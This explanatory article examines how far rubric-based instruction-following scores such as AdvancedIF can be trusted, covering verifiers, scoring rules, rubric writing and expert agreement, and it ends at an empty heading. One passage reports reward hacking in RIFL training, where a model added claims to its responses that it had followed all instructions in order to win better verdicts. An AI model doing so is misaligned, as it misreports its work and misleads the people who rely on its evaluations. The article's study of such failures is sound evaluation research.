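# Rubric-based evaluation of advanced instruction following: how far the scores can be trusted

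## What a rubric score is and how it is produced

Rubric-based evaluation measures how well a language model follows instructions that a simple computer program cannot check. For every test request, or prompt, somebody writes a rubric, which is a list of yes-or-no questions about the response, such as whether it keeps a friendly tone or leaves out a topic the user wanted to avoid. Each question is called a criterion. A second language model, the verifier (many papers call it a judge or a grader), reads the response and answers the questions. The score is the percentage of criteria, or of whole prompts, that pass.

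Developers use the method chiefly for advanced instruction following, the ability to obey many requirements, called constraints, at once. Some constraints may come from messages early in a conversation and others from the system prompt, the standing text that a developer gives a model before any user writes to it. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of the same name, which Meta first published in November 2025. Human specialists wrote and reviewed its 1,645 prompts and their rubrics (expert curation). Companies have since quoted AdvancedIF scores for new models, and leaderboards rank models by them, but the scores do not all measure the same quantity.

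### From programs to rubrics

IFEval, an older benchmark from 2023 that is still widely cited, contains only constraints a program can check. Surge AI (2025) counts 25 types of them and gives an example prompt that asks for a short research proposal on how language evolves, with no commas, no letter "c" and at least 250 words. A few lines of code can check whether a response meets these constraints, but not whether the proposal makes sense. Surge AI points out that complete nonsense would earn full marks as long as it avoided the forbidden characters. Real users ask for a professional tone, or for restaurants that suit a vegetarian, and code that counts words or characters cannot check whether a response meets those requests.

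Surge AI, a data-labelling company, is an interested party. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, the preprint of the same paper, name it as the vendor they worked with on the prompts and rubrics. The company's description of IFEval is still easy to check, and published scores are partly consistent with its complaint. Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model, scores 89.9% on IFEval and 51.4% on AdvancedIF, though that gap may simply reflect harder prompts and a stricter scoring rule.

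IFBench, a newer benchmark with 58 constraints of its own, allows a cleaner comparison with IFEval because programs check the responses in both. *STAIF* (2026), a paper on training models to follow complex instructions, reports that GPT-4.1 satisfies every constraint on 87.8% of IFEval's prompts but only 38.7% of IFBench's. The checking method cannot explain the drop. Either the newer constraints are harder, or models had adapted to IFEval's small set, which would agree with Surge AI's remark that laboratories optimise for the IFEval score. Either way, a high IFEval score is a poor guide to how a model handles unfamiliar kinds of constraint.

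Programmatic checks are still in use. Ai2 (2026), the research institute behind IFBench, reports that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis added the benchmark to its Intelligence Index in 2025. Programs are attractive because they return the same verdict every time, cost almost nothing to run, and have code that anyone can read to see what counts as success. A rubric can also measure tone, relevance and memory of earlier messages, but it requires expert labour and a verifier that makes mistakes. AdvancedIF risks these mistakes even where it could avoid them, because it also uses its verifier for constraints that a program could count, such as the number of items in a list.

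### How AdvancedIF works

He and colleagues divide the benchmark's dialogues into three categories. A turn is one user message together with the model's reply.

| Category | Dialogues | Mean turns | Mean criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex single-turn instructions | 402 | 1.00 | 7.44 |
| Context carried over several turns | 736 | 7.69 | 6.08 |
| System prompt steerability | 507 | 11.21 | 9.81 |

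A single-turn prompt puts six or more instructions in one message, mixing requirements for tone, format, length and spelling with things to leave out and conditions to observe. The carried-context category includes instructions from the first message that hold for the whole conversation, successive edits of one document, and abrupt changes of topic after which the earlier material no longer belongs in the answer. In the third category, the developer sets the constraints. Surge AI gives the example of a fitness coach that has to sound bubbly, use no more than two emojis and no exclamation points, and put the user's safety first. The user mentions a torn knee ligament in one message and in the next asks for an exercise and meal plan to look "ripped" at a wedding in two months. A good response takes the injury into account even though the latest message doesn't mention it.

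For the multi-turn prompts, the expert first chats with a language model and then writes the final instruction. The prompt stays in the collection only if the model's response to that instruction fails. This selection keeps the benchmark hard, but it means a failure rate on AdvancedIF doesn't estimate how often a model fails its ordinary users. As He and colleagues acknowledge, the prompts also may not represent the full range of real applications.

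The expert who writes the prompt also writes its rubric of up to 20 criteria, which other people review over several rounds. The criteria apply only to the final response, though they can include constraints from earlier messages. The score can therefore miss drift or a faulty edit midway through the conversation, a limitation He et al. acknowledge. They also excluded ambiguous requests and requests that overlap with other abilities, such as factual accuracy, so a response can meet every criterion and still contain a false statement.

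### From a request to a score

One published example has three turns. The user first wants 10 to 15 family-friendly songs, then rules out the Beatles, and finally asks for songs that have not come up before. The expert's rubric has four criteria: whether all the songs are family-friendly, whether there are 10 to 15, whether the list excludes the Beatles, and whether the songs differ from the earlier suggestions.

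Suppose a model replies with twelve songs, all suitable for children and none by the Beatles, but one of them was already in its first list. The verifier receives the conversation so far, the user's latest message, the response and the rubric in a single text. It returns an answer for each criterion, then a final YES or NO for the whole rubric. By default the verifier is o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, which He and colleagues chose for its reasoning ability and low cost. If it makes no mistake, it returns yes for the first three criteria, no for the fourth and a final NO.

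How much the song list adds to the score depends on the counting rule. The criterion pass rate is the share of individual criteria that the verifier judges to be met, which here is three out of four, or 75%. The all-criteria pass rate is the share of prompts on which the response meets every criterion, so the song list adds nothing to it. AdvancedIF's official score uses the all-criteria rule, so a list with one repeated song scores the same as an empty reply.

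The all-or-nothing rule has some merit. A user who sets four firm requirements has no use for a response that breaks one of them, and partial credit would let a model collect points from the easy criteria while failing the hard one. The criterion pass rate, unlike the strict rule, separates a near miss from a response that ignored the request. Other benchmarks use different names for the same distinction. FollowBench, an earlier rubric-based benchmark, reports hard and soft satisfaction rates, and IFEval reports prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy.

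The gap between the two rates grows as rubrics get longer. If a model met each criterion with probability 0.85 and its failures were independent, it would meet all eight criteria in a rubric with probability 0.85⁸, or about 0.27. Real failures tend to cluster, because a difficult prompt causes several at once, so the true figure would probably lie between 27% and 85%. Converting one rate into the other therefore requires the verdicts on the individual prompts.

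### The published scores

The table gives the all-criteria pass rates, in percent, that He and colleagues reported for models with reasoning mode on. These results are from late 2025 and are now out of date.

| Model | Single-turn | Carried context | System prompt | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.9 | 73.9 | 72.8 | 77.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4 | 73.3 | 67.3 | 74.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5 | 67.1 | 59.5 | 68.4 |
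| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75.9 | 61.8 | 53.8 | 63.8 |

All four models did best on single-turn prompts, even though these have more criteria on average than the carried-context prompts. So the number of criteria alone cannot explain the difficulty, and the length of the conversation seems to matter. The two explanations are harder to separate for the system-prompt category, which has both the longest conversations and the longest rubrics.

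The last column is the unweighted mean of the three category scores, so the 402 single-turn prompts count as much as the 736 carried-context ones. Weighting by the number of prompts would lower GPT-5's figure from 77.9% to 76.7%.

These numbers come from the July 2026 conference version, which differs from the preprint in places. For Gemini 3 Pro with its reasoning set to the minimum, He and colleagues reported an average of 74.5% in the preprint and 69.4% in the conference version, while every other average stayed the same. This 5.1-point revision is larger than the 3.2-point gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro in the table. It also changes the conclusion about extra reasoning, which made almost no difference to this model's score in the preprint but adds 5.3 points in the conference version.

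The highest score now displayed is 86.7%, on Mercor's *AdvancedIF* page, which lists neither a model nor a verifier beside it. Mercor, a company that sells expert-written datasets and runs its own benchmarks, attributes the result to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on its overview page, *APEX Benchmarks*. Next are Gemini 3.6 Flash (85.3%), Qwen3.8-Max (85.1%), Claude Fable 5.1 (84.2%) and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (84.0%). Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* names Gemini 3.5 Flash as the verifier, so these scores do not come from o3-mini. Mercor runs each prompt four times at maximum reasoning effort and combines the results into one figure labelled "pass@1", which ordinarily means the share of prompts a model passes on a single attempt. The page does not explicitly say that a response must meet every criterion to pass, but that is the likelier reading because Mercor uses a different label, "mean score",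 for several other rubric benchmarks.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 8.8 points higher than GPT-5 did in late 2025 and 12 points higher than its own predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. Because the verifier changed along with the models, it is impossible to tell from the two sets of scores how much of this is progress. Running both verifiers on the same responses would answer the question. It would also help with a smaller worry, that the new verifier belongs to the same family as the two leading models. Scoring those models slightly too high would be enough to produce the 1.6-point gap between first and third place.

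Other published figures are less comparable to the official score than they look. Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) lists AdvancedIF scores of 85 for the company's reasoning model of the same name and 86 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note under the table explains that these are "rubric-level scores", meaning criterion pass rates, and the report describes the verifier only as "a calibrated LLM judge". LLM Stats' *AdvancedIF* page, a public ranking, omits the note, puts MAI-Thinking-1 first and calls its 85.0% the highest AdvancedIF score. That figure does not show that the Microsoft model is ahead of GPT-5, which scored 77.9%, because a model that meets 85% of individual criteria could easily pass well under 77.9% of whole prompts.

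*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports its results better, because it gives both rates and defines them. But its experiments cover only the single-turn category, which was the easiest of the three for every model in the table above, so its results are not comparable with a three-category mean either.

### Where the number can go wrong

These differences arise in aggregation, the step that turns verdicts into a percentage. They are the easiest problems to fix, because labelling the score carefully would be enough. Problems can also arise earlier, in the criteria and the verdicts, and later, once developers train models on the score.

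Criteria can be flawed, as the song list shows. Sensible people may disagree about whether a song is family-friendly, and the rule against the Beatles leaves open whether a cover of a Beatles song is allowed. A rubric can also omit something the user cared about, and even a perfect verifier won't catch the omission. Verifiers also make errors. o3-mini agreed with human experts on 86.4% of single criteria, and under the all-criteria rule one mistaken "no" is enough to fail a good response. A model trained on a verifier's verdicts may learn to get better verdicts without following instructions any better, which researchers call reward hacking. This happened in early experiments with RIFL, the training method He and colleagues present alongside the benchmark, when their model began adding claims to its responses that it had followed all the instructions.

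Two terms from measurement theory, reliability and validity, help to sort such faults. Reliability is how consistently the same response gets the same result on a second run or from another competent grader. Validity is how well a score measures what it is supposed to measure. IFEval has almost perfect reliability because a program does the grading, but Surge AI's nonsensical research proposal would receive the same undeserved full marks on every run. Mercor's four runs per prompt make its figures steadier but don't correct a criterion that measures the wrong thing.

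Rubric-based scoring gives up some reliability for a better chance at validity. Whether this is worthwhile depends first on the verifier's accuracy, which a single percentage describes poorly. Suppose experts have determined the correct verdict on 100 criteria, of which 80 are met and 20 violated, and a verifier then grades the same 100.

| | Verifier marks as met | Verifier marks as violated | Total |
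|---|---|---|---|
| Truly met | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Truly violated | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The verifier is right in 76 + 12 = 88 cases, an accuracy of 0.88. This is only slightly better than the 0.80 that a verifier would reach on the same criteria by marking all of them as met without reading the response.

Sensitivity is the share of truly met criteria that the verifier marks as met, here 76/80 = 0.95. Specificity is the share of truly violated criteria that it marks as violated, here 12/20 = 0.60. The other eight violated criteria (40%) are false passes.

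Many papers instead report F1 scores, which are calculated separately for each label. Precision is the share of the verifier's uses of a label that are correct, and recall is the share of the cases deserving the label that receive it. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. For "met", precision is 76/84 = 0.905 and recall is 0.95, so F1 is 0.927. For "violated", precision is 12/16 = 0.75 and recall is 0.60, so F1 is 0.667.

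Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, (0.927 + 0.667)/2, or about 0.80. Both labels count equally, so the many easy "met" verdicts cannot outweigh the rarer violations. The verifier that passes everything gets 0.889 for "met" and zero for "violated", so its macro-F1 is only 0.44.

Macro-F1 does not show the direction of the errors, though. A stricter verifier might mark 72 of the 80 met criteria as met and catch 14 of the 20 violations. Its macro-F1 would be 0.79, practically the same as the first verifier's, but it would report 78 criteria as met where the first reports 84. The true number is 80, so the first verifier overstates the tested model's performance and the stricter one slightly understates it. This difference is visible only when sensitivity and specificity appear together.

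## Writing criteria that capture the request

To avoid missing or inventing requirements, a careful rubric author restates what the user wants and why, splits that into criteria, has a second expert review them, and then tests each criterion on the verifier.

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes all four steps for ComplexConstraints, a benchmark from Surge AI. Its public part has 75 single-turn prompts with 1,559 criteria in total, and a separate set has 1,000 prompts for training models. An expert drafts a prompt (for example, a scheduling task with many interlocking conditions) and a reference response, then writes the rubric against that response. A second expert reviews the work, and a senior reviewer settles any disagreement. Each rubric has 10 to 40 criteria, with a median of 19, whereas AdvancedIF averages between seven and eight per prompt.

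The AdvancedIF procedure that He and colleagues describe is shorter. The person who writes the prompt also writes the rubric, and others review it. This keeps the criteria close to what the request meant, since that person knows the meaning best. He and colleagues do not mention testing individual criteria on the verifier.

### The letter or the purpose

ComplexConstraints describes reading several model responses to the prompt and restating the user's aim before writing any criteria. Surge AI illustrates the reason with a user who asks how to get the last three characters of each filename and adds that the goal is to extract the file extensions, which are not always three characters long.

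| File | Last three characters | Everything after the final dot |
|---|---|---|
| report.pdf | pdf | pdf |
| photo.jpeg | peg | jpeg |
| main.c | n.c | c |

A literal criterion would check whether the response shows how to get the last three characters. A response that does this would pass even though its method gives the wrong extension for two of the three files, while one that takes everything after the final dot would fail even though it does what the user needs. Both verdicts reverse if the criterion instead checks whether the method returns the extension, whatever its length.

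This case is easy because the user states the purpose. Often the rubric's author has to infer it. In an example from Mehta and colleagues, a user asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in that language. A list of beginner's vocabulary fits the words of the request, but the summary shows the user is well past that stage.

Most people would probably agree with the author here too, but every such inference puts some of the author's judgement into the score. Failing an unstated criterion is weaker evidence of poor instruction following than breaking a word limit, because the response may fit a different reading of the request. ComplexConstraints labels each criterion as explicit or implicit, so the two kinds could be scored separately, but its headline figure combines them.

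### How finely to split a request

Guidance for rubric writers usually recommends atomic criteria, which each test a single thing. The guidelines in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) are typical. Under these guidelines, a rubric writer should use one criterion to check whether a response names George Washington as the first US president and another to check whether it mentions his two terms. Each criterion should also contain its own answer. "Mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa" is better than "Mentions the capital city of Canada" because the verifier doesn't need to recall the capital.

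*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) lists bundled criteria as a fault because they prevent consistent partial credit. It also lists unexplained subjective terms, as when a rubric gives all ten points for a summary that is "clear and sufficiently detailed".

The way a rubric's author splits requirements into criteria can change the criterion pass rate by several points, which is one more reason not to compare such rates across benchmarks. One of AdvancedIF's published rubrics, for a list of hikes in the Ozarks, has a single criterion that asks for the trail name in a header that is bold, italic and underlined. In the graded response that He and colleagues print, the headers are only bold, so the expert marks that criterion as violated and the other six as met, for a pass rate of 6/7, or 86%. If each style had its own criterion, the same response would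 have met seven out of nine, or 78%. Under the all-criteria rule, the response fails either way.

Criteria can also be split too finely. Mehta and colleagues argue that atomicity "applied literally" makes scores worse, and they aim for the smallest unit that is still meaningful. Suppose a user wants a meeting time that suits three colleagues. With one criterion per colleague, a time that only two of them can make earns two-thirds of the credit, even though it doesn't meet the user's need. A single criterion covering all three colleagues avoids this. The all-criteria rule does too, but under that rule each extra criterion gives the verifier another chance to fail a good response by mistake.

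Long rubrics also make the expert review more important. If 1% of a benchmark's criteria were so badly written that no response could satisfy them, and these were scattered at random, about 7% of prompts would be impossible to pass with 7.6 criteria per prompt, as in AdvancedIF (1 − 0.99^7.6). With 20.8, the average in ComplexConstraints, the figure would be about 19%. He and colleagues do not report how many criteria their reviewers changed or removed. That number would give some idea of the error rate before review and perhaps after it.

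### The flip test

The last step is to test the criterion with the verifier. The author grades a reference response by hand and checks that the verifier gives the same verdict. If the verdicts differ, the author looks for an ambiguity in the criterion's wording and revises it. The author then runs a flip test, editing the response so that the correct verdict reverses and checking that the verifier's verdict reverses too.

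The edit matters because a verifier that passes everything would also mark a good reference response as meeting the criterion. The author can distinguish it from a verifier that actually checks the criterion only by deliberately editing the response to violate it. In the terms of the previous section, the response that meets the criterion tests the verifier's sensitivity, and the edited version tests its specificity.

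Mehta and colleagues give an example of a verifier being too strict. A criterion required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the verifier flagged the phrase "his heart". This was defensible, since both words begin with the same letter, but few readers of poetry would call it alliteration. The author rewrote the criterion to specify the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds, which excludes the phrase because "his" is normally unstressed. The verifier's judgments then matched the author's on both the original and the edited poem.

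The test takes little work and targets the right problem, but one response and one edit give only two observations per criterion, and the author chooses both. A verifier may catch a glaring violation and still miss a subtle one. The result also applies only to the verifier used, so a benchmark that switches verifiers, as Mercor did with AdvancedIF, would have to repeat the test. Authors who revise until the verifier agrees may also drift towards criteria that are easy for it to grade. In their account of the test, Mehta and colleagues do not say how many criteria needed repair, so it is hard to judge how much the step improves a rubric.

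### What expert authorship adds

All this work is expensive, and a language model can write a rubric in seconds. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured what is lost when a model writes the rubric. They collected 1,147 pairs of responses for which people had already chosen the better one. Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged the drafts, keeping only the criteria that had consensus. Each finished rubric has 2 to 10 yes-or-no items.

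A language model then picked the better response in each pair with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with the expert rubric. Everything else stayed the same. For four of the seven models, the table shows the percentage of pairs in which the model agreed with the human choice.

| Model | No rubric | Its own rubric | Expert rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
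| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Replacing the model's own rubric with the expert one added 22.1 to 28.3 points across all seven models. The commonly quoted 27 points is typical of that range. Generating more rubrics did not help: GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four rubrics per prompt and 46.8% with 32.

Human graders had the same difficulty. On a sample of 100 pairs, they chose correctly 92% of the time with expert rubrics and 61% of the time with rubrics written by Gemini. This is good evidence that the generated rubrics were at fault, not just the models that applied them.

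The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary prompts, because Zhang and colleagues favoured pairs in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. That selection also explains why two models in the table did worse than chance without a rubric. The study measured whether a rubric helps to pick the better of two responses, not whether a response obeys its instructions, so we cannot infer from the 27 points how far an AdvancedIF score would move if a model had written the rubrics.

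Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, have since almost closed the gap with a different method. They built a bank of about 1,000 general criteria from 36,591 pairs of preferred and rejected responses, then trained a small network to select six criteria for each new prompt. Their method reached 82.8% on RubricBench, compared with 83.1% for expert rubrics and 59.0% for rubrics the same judge wrote itself.

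This impressive result does not carry over easily to checklists like AdvancedIF's. When Sun and colleagues gave the six selected criteria equal weight, accuracy dropped to 64.3%. Most of the advantage therefore depended on the learned weights, which don't apply in a benchmark that requires a response to meet every criterion.

The learned and expert rubrics also led to different choices on 26.8% of the pairs. In one pair, where a user wanted a polished version of a self-introduction, the learned rubric favoured a tidy list of suggestions, while the expert rubric required the revised text. The expert rubrics were sometimes wrong too. For a short email reply, the expert rubric weighted completeness so heavily that it favoured a version with topics the user had never asked for.

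Methods that write a new rubric for each prompt still fall well short of expert rubrics. In *From Cases to Criteria*, Deng, Huang and Zhao (2026) gave a generator access to expert rubrics for related requests. On 230 held-out RubricBench prompts, accuracy rose from 47.1% to 53.3%, which closed 22% of the gap to expert rubrics.

### Measuring a generator against experts

He and colleagues report a more encouraging figure. They fine-tuned Llama 4 Maverick on 20,000 to 30,000 expert-written pairs of prompts and rubrics so that it could generate rubrics for training, not for the benchmark itself. On held-out prompts, another language model matched the generated criteria with the experts'. The F1 score, which combines precision (the share of generated criteria that the experts also wrote) and recall (the share of the experts' criteria that the generator found), rose from 0.639 to 0.790 with fine-tuning.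 If precision and recall were equal, the fine-tuned generator would still miss about one in five of the experts' criteria, and about one in five of its own would have no expert counterpart.

An F1 score of this kind depends heavily on what counts as a match. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) generated rubrics for HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written criteria. Their F1 scores were around 0.5 under one definition of a match and as low as 0.1 under a stricter one. On RubricBench, which also requires strict matches, the best of five generators reached only 0.38. He et al. do not publish the instructions they gave their matching model, so their 0.790 is better read as an improvement over 0.639 than as an absolute grade.

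Skalnes and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs no matching and resembles a flip test for whole rubrics. A model edits a response until it should meet every criterion in the generated rubric. The researchers then grade the original and the edited response against the expert rubric and calculate

transfer = (net number of expert criteria that go from failed to met) / (number of expert criteria failed at the start).

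If a response at first fails five expert criteria and the edit fixes one without breaking any others, transfer is 0.2. On 105 HealthBench prompts, edits based on rubrics from the small open model Qwen3.8-27B did not improve responses on the expert criteria, and edits based on rubrics from Anthropic's Opus 5 improved them slightly. The effect was much larger when the model edited responses to fail the generated rubric, which usually made them do worse on the expert rubric too. Developers may therefore be able to use generated rubrics to detect that a model has got worse, even where the rubrics are a poor guide to improving it.

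A developer may want a generator's rubrics to help pick the better response, as well as to agree closely with experts' rubrics. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) reports that further training made a generator's rubrics less like the experts', but accuracy at picking the better response on chat prompts barely changed, from 52.7% to 52.3%. For a benchmark, though, the content of the criteria matters in its own right, because the score is supposed to show whether a model did what the user asked.

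### How generated rubrics go wrong

Rubric generators often invent requirements. In RubricBench, between 54% and 76% of the criteria from the five generators matched nothing in the expert rubric, though some of these may be sensible points that the experts overlooked. Zhang and colleagues had a model rate how necessary each criterion was. It gave the lowest rating, for requirements that are irrelevant or made up, to 17.9% of the generated criteria and 10.1% of the human ones.

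In one RubricBench example, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The expert rubric checks whether the response notices the gap and asks for the rate. The generated rubric checks the calculation, so a response that assumes 3% and computes a figure passes, while one that asks for the missing rate fails.

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, call such inventions phantom criteria. They study agents that operate a web browser, but the problem is the same. In one example, the request was to find a live music event on Eventbrite and songs by its artists on Spotify. The generated rubric also required ticket information, event links and Spotify addresses. An agent that found the event and the songs but met none of the three extra criteria would have done everything the user asked, yet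 its criterion pass rate would be 2/5 (40%) and it would fail under the all-criteria rule.

Criteria that depend on one another distort scores in a different way. Rosset and colleagues describe a rubric that first checks whether the agent identified the right neighbourhood and then whether it searched for hotels there. An agent that gets the neighbourhood wrong loses both points for one mistake. The second lost point lowers the criterion pass rate but doesn't change the result under the all-criteria rule.

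Their remedy is to grade each step on whether it was reasonable given what the agent knew at the time. In one task, the agent had to find which member of two boy bands had the longest last name and report his net worth. It lost credit for picking Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, but still received credit for reporting Timberlake's net worth. This makes sense if the score is meant to diagnose where the agent went wrong. If it is meant to describe the result, the second step should also count as a failure, because the user has the wrong man's net worth. Mehta and colleagues warn against this kind of partial credit.

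Rosset and colleagues also found that a model that wrote and applied a rubric in a single step tended to write criteria lenient enough for the agent to satisfy. They now generate the rubric from the task alone. Zhang and colleagues' annotators likewise worked without seeing any responses, but ComplexConstraints uses criteria whose writers read several responses first. Reading responses helps a rubric writer spot ambiguities and judge how hard a prompt is, but it may also lead the writer to base the criteria on the answers that current models give.

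### What curation leaves open

AdvancedIF keeps a multi-turn prompt only if a model fails it. A model will always fail a prompt whose demands contradict each other, so the filter raises the share of contradictory prompts. Suppose, for illustration, that experts draft 1,000 prompts, of which 50 are contradictory, and the model fails 30% of the other 950. The filter keeps 285 sound prompts and all 50 contradictory ones, so the contradictory share rises from 5% to 15%. The rounds of expert review should remove many of these, but the filter makes the reviewers' job harder. Even after review, prompts chosen because one model failed them may be unusually hard for closely related models.

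Mehta and colleagues also adjust difficulty. Their task writers grade responses from leading models while they work, and tune each task so that models succeed only some of the time. Yet the paper describes the benchmark's difficulty as "not artificially engineered". In June 2026 the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 40.4% of the prompts, a figure that partly reflects the difficulty the writers were aiming for.

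AdvancedIF's criteria apply only to the final response, and the earlier replies in each conversation come from the model that the expert chatted with, not from the model under test. A high score therefore shows that a model can take over another model's conversation and follow the instructions in it. Extra criteria could not show whether the model would have followed those instructions over ten turns of its own, because it never writes those turns.

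When the same person writes the prompt and the rubric, they know what the request meant, but they may base a criterion on something they had in mind and never wrote down, which the model cannot see. Reviewers might notice this, but they start from a finished rubric, and it is easier to approve a plausible list than to think of what is missing from it. A stronger check would be to have a second expert write their own rubric from the prompt alone, then compare the two. The RubricBench annotators worked this way, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how closely the two drafts agreed.

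The two benchmarks do not provide independent support for this way of writing rubrics. Mehta and colleagues, who work at Surge AI, call AdvancedIF independently designed, although their company supplied its prompts and rubrics. Surge AI, which sells such data, also cites the RubricBench gap as an argument for human rubrics over generated ones. That gap is better evidence than the company's own results because it comes from researchers at Tencent and several universities, but it supports expert authorship in general, not Surge AI's particular procedure.

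## Checking whether experts agree

Two experts can disagree even when a rubric is carefully written. They may write different criteria for the same prompt, or reach different verdicts on whether a response meets the same criterion. In the song example from the first section, the expert wrote four criteria, but another expert might have added a fifth asking for each artist's name, because a parent needs it to find the song. A response with twelve suitable titles and no artists would pass the first rubric and fail the second, even if the two experts agreed on the verdict for all five criteria.

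Grading the same responses against two separately written rubrics would show how often this happens, but none of the agreement studies below did so. Their raters all worked from a finished list of criteria, so the studies measure only whether people apply criteria the same way.

AdvancedIF and ComplexConstraints lack even that number. Neither He and colleagues nor Mehta and colleagues report how often their experts agreed on criteria or verdicts. The benchmarks' dataset cards, written by He and colleagues and by Surge AI, don't give a figure either. Both teams had experts review each other's work, but a reviewer can settle every dispute without anyone recording how many there were.

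The missing rate of agreement between experts would have taken fairly little work to measure. He et al. collected expert verdicts on responses to about 19,000 prompts to train their own verifier. AdvancedIF has about 12,400 criteria. If two experts had separately graded one response to each of a tenth of its prompts, they would have produced over 1,200 pairs of verdicts, enough to estimate their rate of agreement to within two or three percentage points.

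### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure, raw agreement, is the share of verdicts on which two raters agree. It is misleading when most criteria are met, because two raters who each marked 88% of criteria as met at random would agree 79% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement is the product of the two raters' shares of "met" verdicts plus the product of their shares of "violated" verdicts. The table shows two pairs of raters, with each pair agreeing on 88 of 100 verdicts.

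| Both mark met | Both mark violated | Raters differ | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 6 | 12 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| 44 | 44 | 12 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

The 12 disagreements split evenly, so each rater in the first pair marks 88 criteria as met and 12 as violated. Chance agreement is 0.88² + 0.12² = 0.789, and kappa is (0.880 − 0.789)/(1 − 0.789) = 0.43. In the second pair, each rater uses each label 50 times, so chance agreement is only 0.5.

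The lower kappa reflects a real problem. When one rater in the first pair reports a violation, the other agrees only half the time (6 out of 12), compared with 88% of the time (44 out of 50) in the second pair. Violations lower a rubric score, so the first pair would often disagree about which responses deserve to fail.

Published results show how much correcting for chance agreement matters. In *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), two language models graded the same research reports against 931 criteria. They agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), three models sorted criteria into factual, procedural and normative types. Raw agreement was slightly higher, at 80%, but kappa was only 0.43 because chance agreement was 65%.

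The second study had three raters, so it needed Fleiss' kappa, which uses the same formula for any number of raters. Observed agreement is the share of rater pairs that agree on an item, averaged over all items. If only two of three raters mark a criterion as met, one of the three pairs agrees, so that criterion counts as 1/3. Chance agreement comes from how often the raters as a group use each label.

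Kappa falls when one label is rare, even if the raters are just as careful. Suppose two raters each judge 95% of criteria correctly and make their mistakes independently. Their kappa is 0.81 if half the criteria are truly met and 0.61 if 90% are. Kappas from datasets with different shares of violations are therefore not directly comparable. The adjectives that often accompany them aren't either, because the same kappa may be called "very good" in one field and "substantial" in another. Readers could calculate whichever measure they prefer from a table showing how often both raters said "met", both said "violated", or they differed.

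### The published figures

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) and *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) report agreement measured while building datasets to test verifiers on instruction following. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed verdicts that physicians gave for HealthBench, a medical benchmark. The table compares the three studies. Values marked "about" are estimated from the published figures.

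| Study | Raters | Share marked met | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, first labelling | Two students per response | 74.6% | about 88% | 0.67 |
| Wen and colleagues, later check | Annotators cross-validating verdicts | 74.6% | about 95% | 0.87 |
| Lee and colleagues | Three annotators, 10% subset | 85.0% | about 97% | 0.88 (Fleiss) |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Usually two physicians | 77.0% | 77.5% | about 0.36 |

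The kappa of 0.67 is probably the best guide to how well two trained people agree when they grade instruction following separately. Wen and colleagues recruited 22 college students, who had to pass a test and complete a tutorial. Two students graded each response, then an inspector re-graded any verdicts on which they differed and discussed them until the group reached a consensus. At that kappa, the two students would have disagreed on about one verdict in eight.

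The later figure of 0.87 is less informative about the criteria. By then the annotators were checking verdicts the group had already discussed, and people tend to accept a reasonable verdict even if they would not have reached it themselves. The figure is evidence that the final labels are good, but two new graders would probably agree less often.

Agreement on AdvancedIF could be higher than 0.67 because its experts also grade easy constraints, such as the number of items in a list. Wen and colleagues used scripts to check the instructions that came with them, so their students didn't have to grade some of the easiest constraints. But AdvancedIF's multi-turn conversations are also much longer, which could lower agreement because a grader has more earlier messages to keep in mind.

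The MCJudgeBench result is weaker than it looks because the sample is small. The benchmark has 141 instructions with 653 constraints, so the sampled tenth contains about 65 constraints. If the sample resembles the rest, only about ten of these are labeled "partial" or "no" rather than "yes". In that case, a kappa of 0.88 means that one annotator differed from the other two on roughly three constraints, and one more such split would lower kappa by about 0.04. The responses also come from a 4-billion-parameter model, whose mistakes may be easier to spot than those of the leading models that AdvancedIF now ranks.

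HealthBench has far more data, with 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case is one response paired with one criterion, and at least 93% of cases had exactly two graders. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, which gives a kappa of about 0.36. The share of criteria met is close to IF-RewardBench's, so unbalanced labels alone don't explain the gap from 0.67. Professional expertise clearly doesn't guarantee agreement, but medical criteria often call for clinical judgement. Agreement on whether a response has 10 to 15 songs should be much higher.

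### What divides the graders

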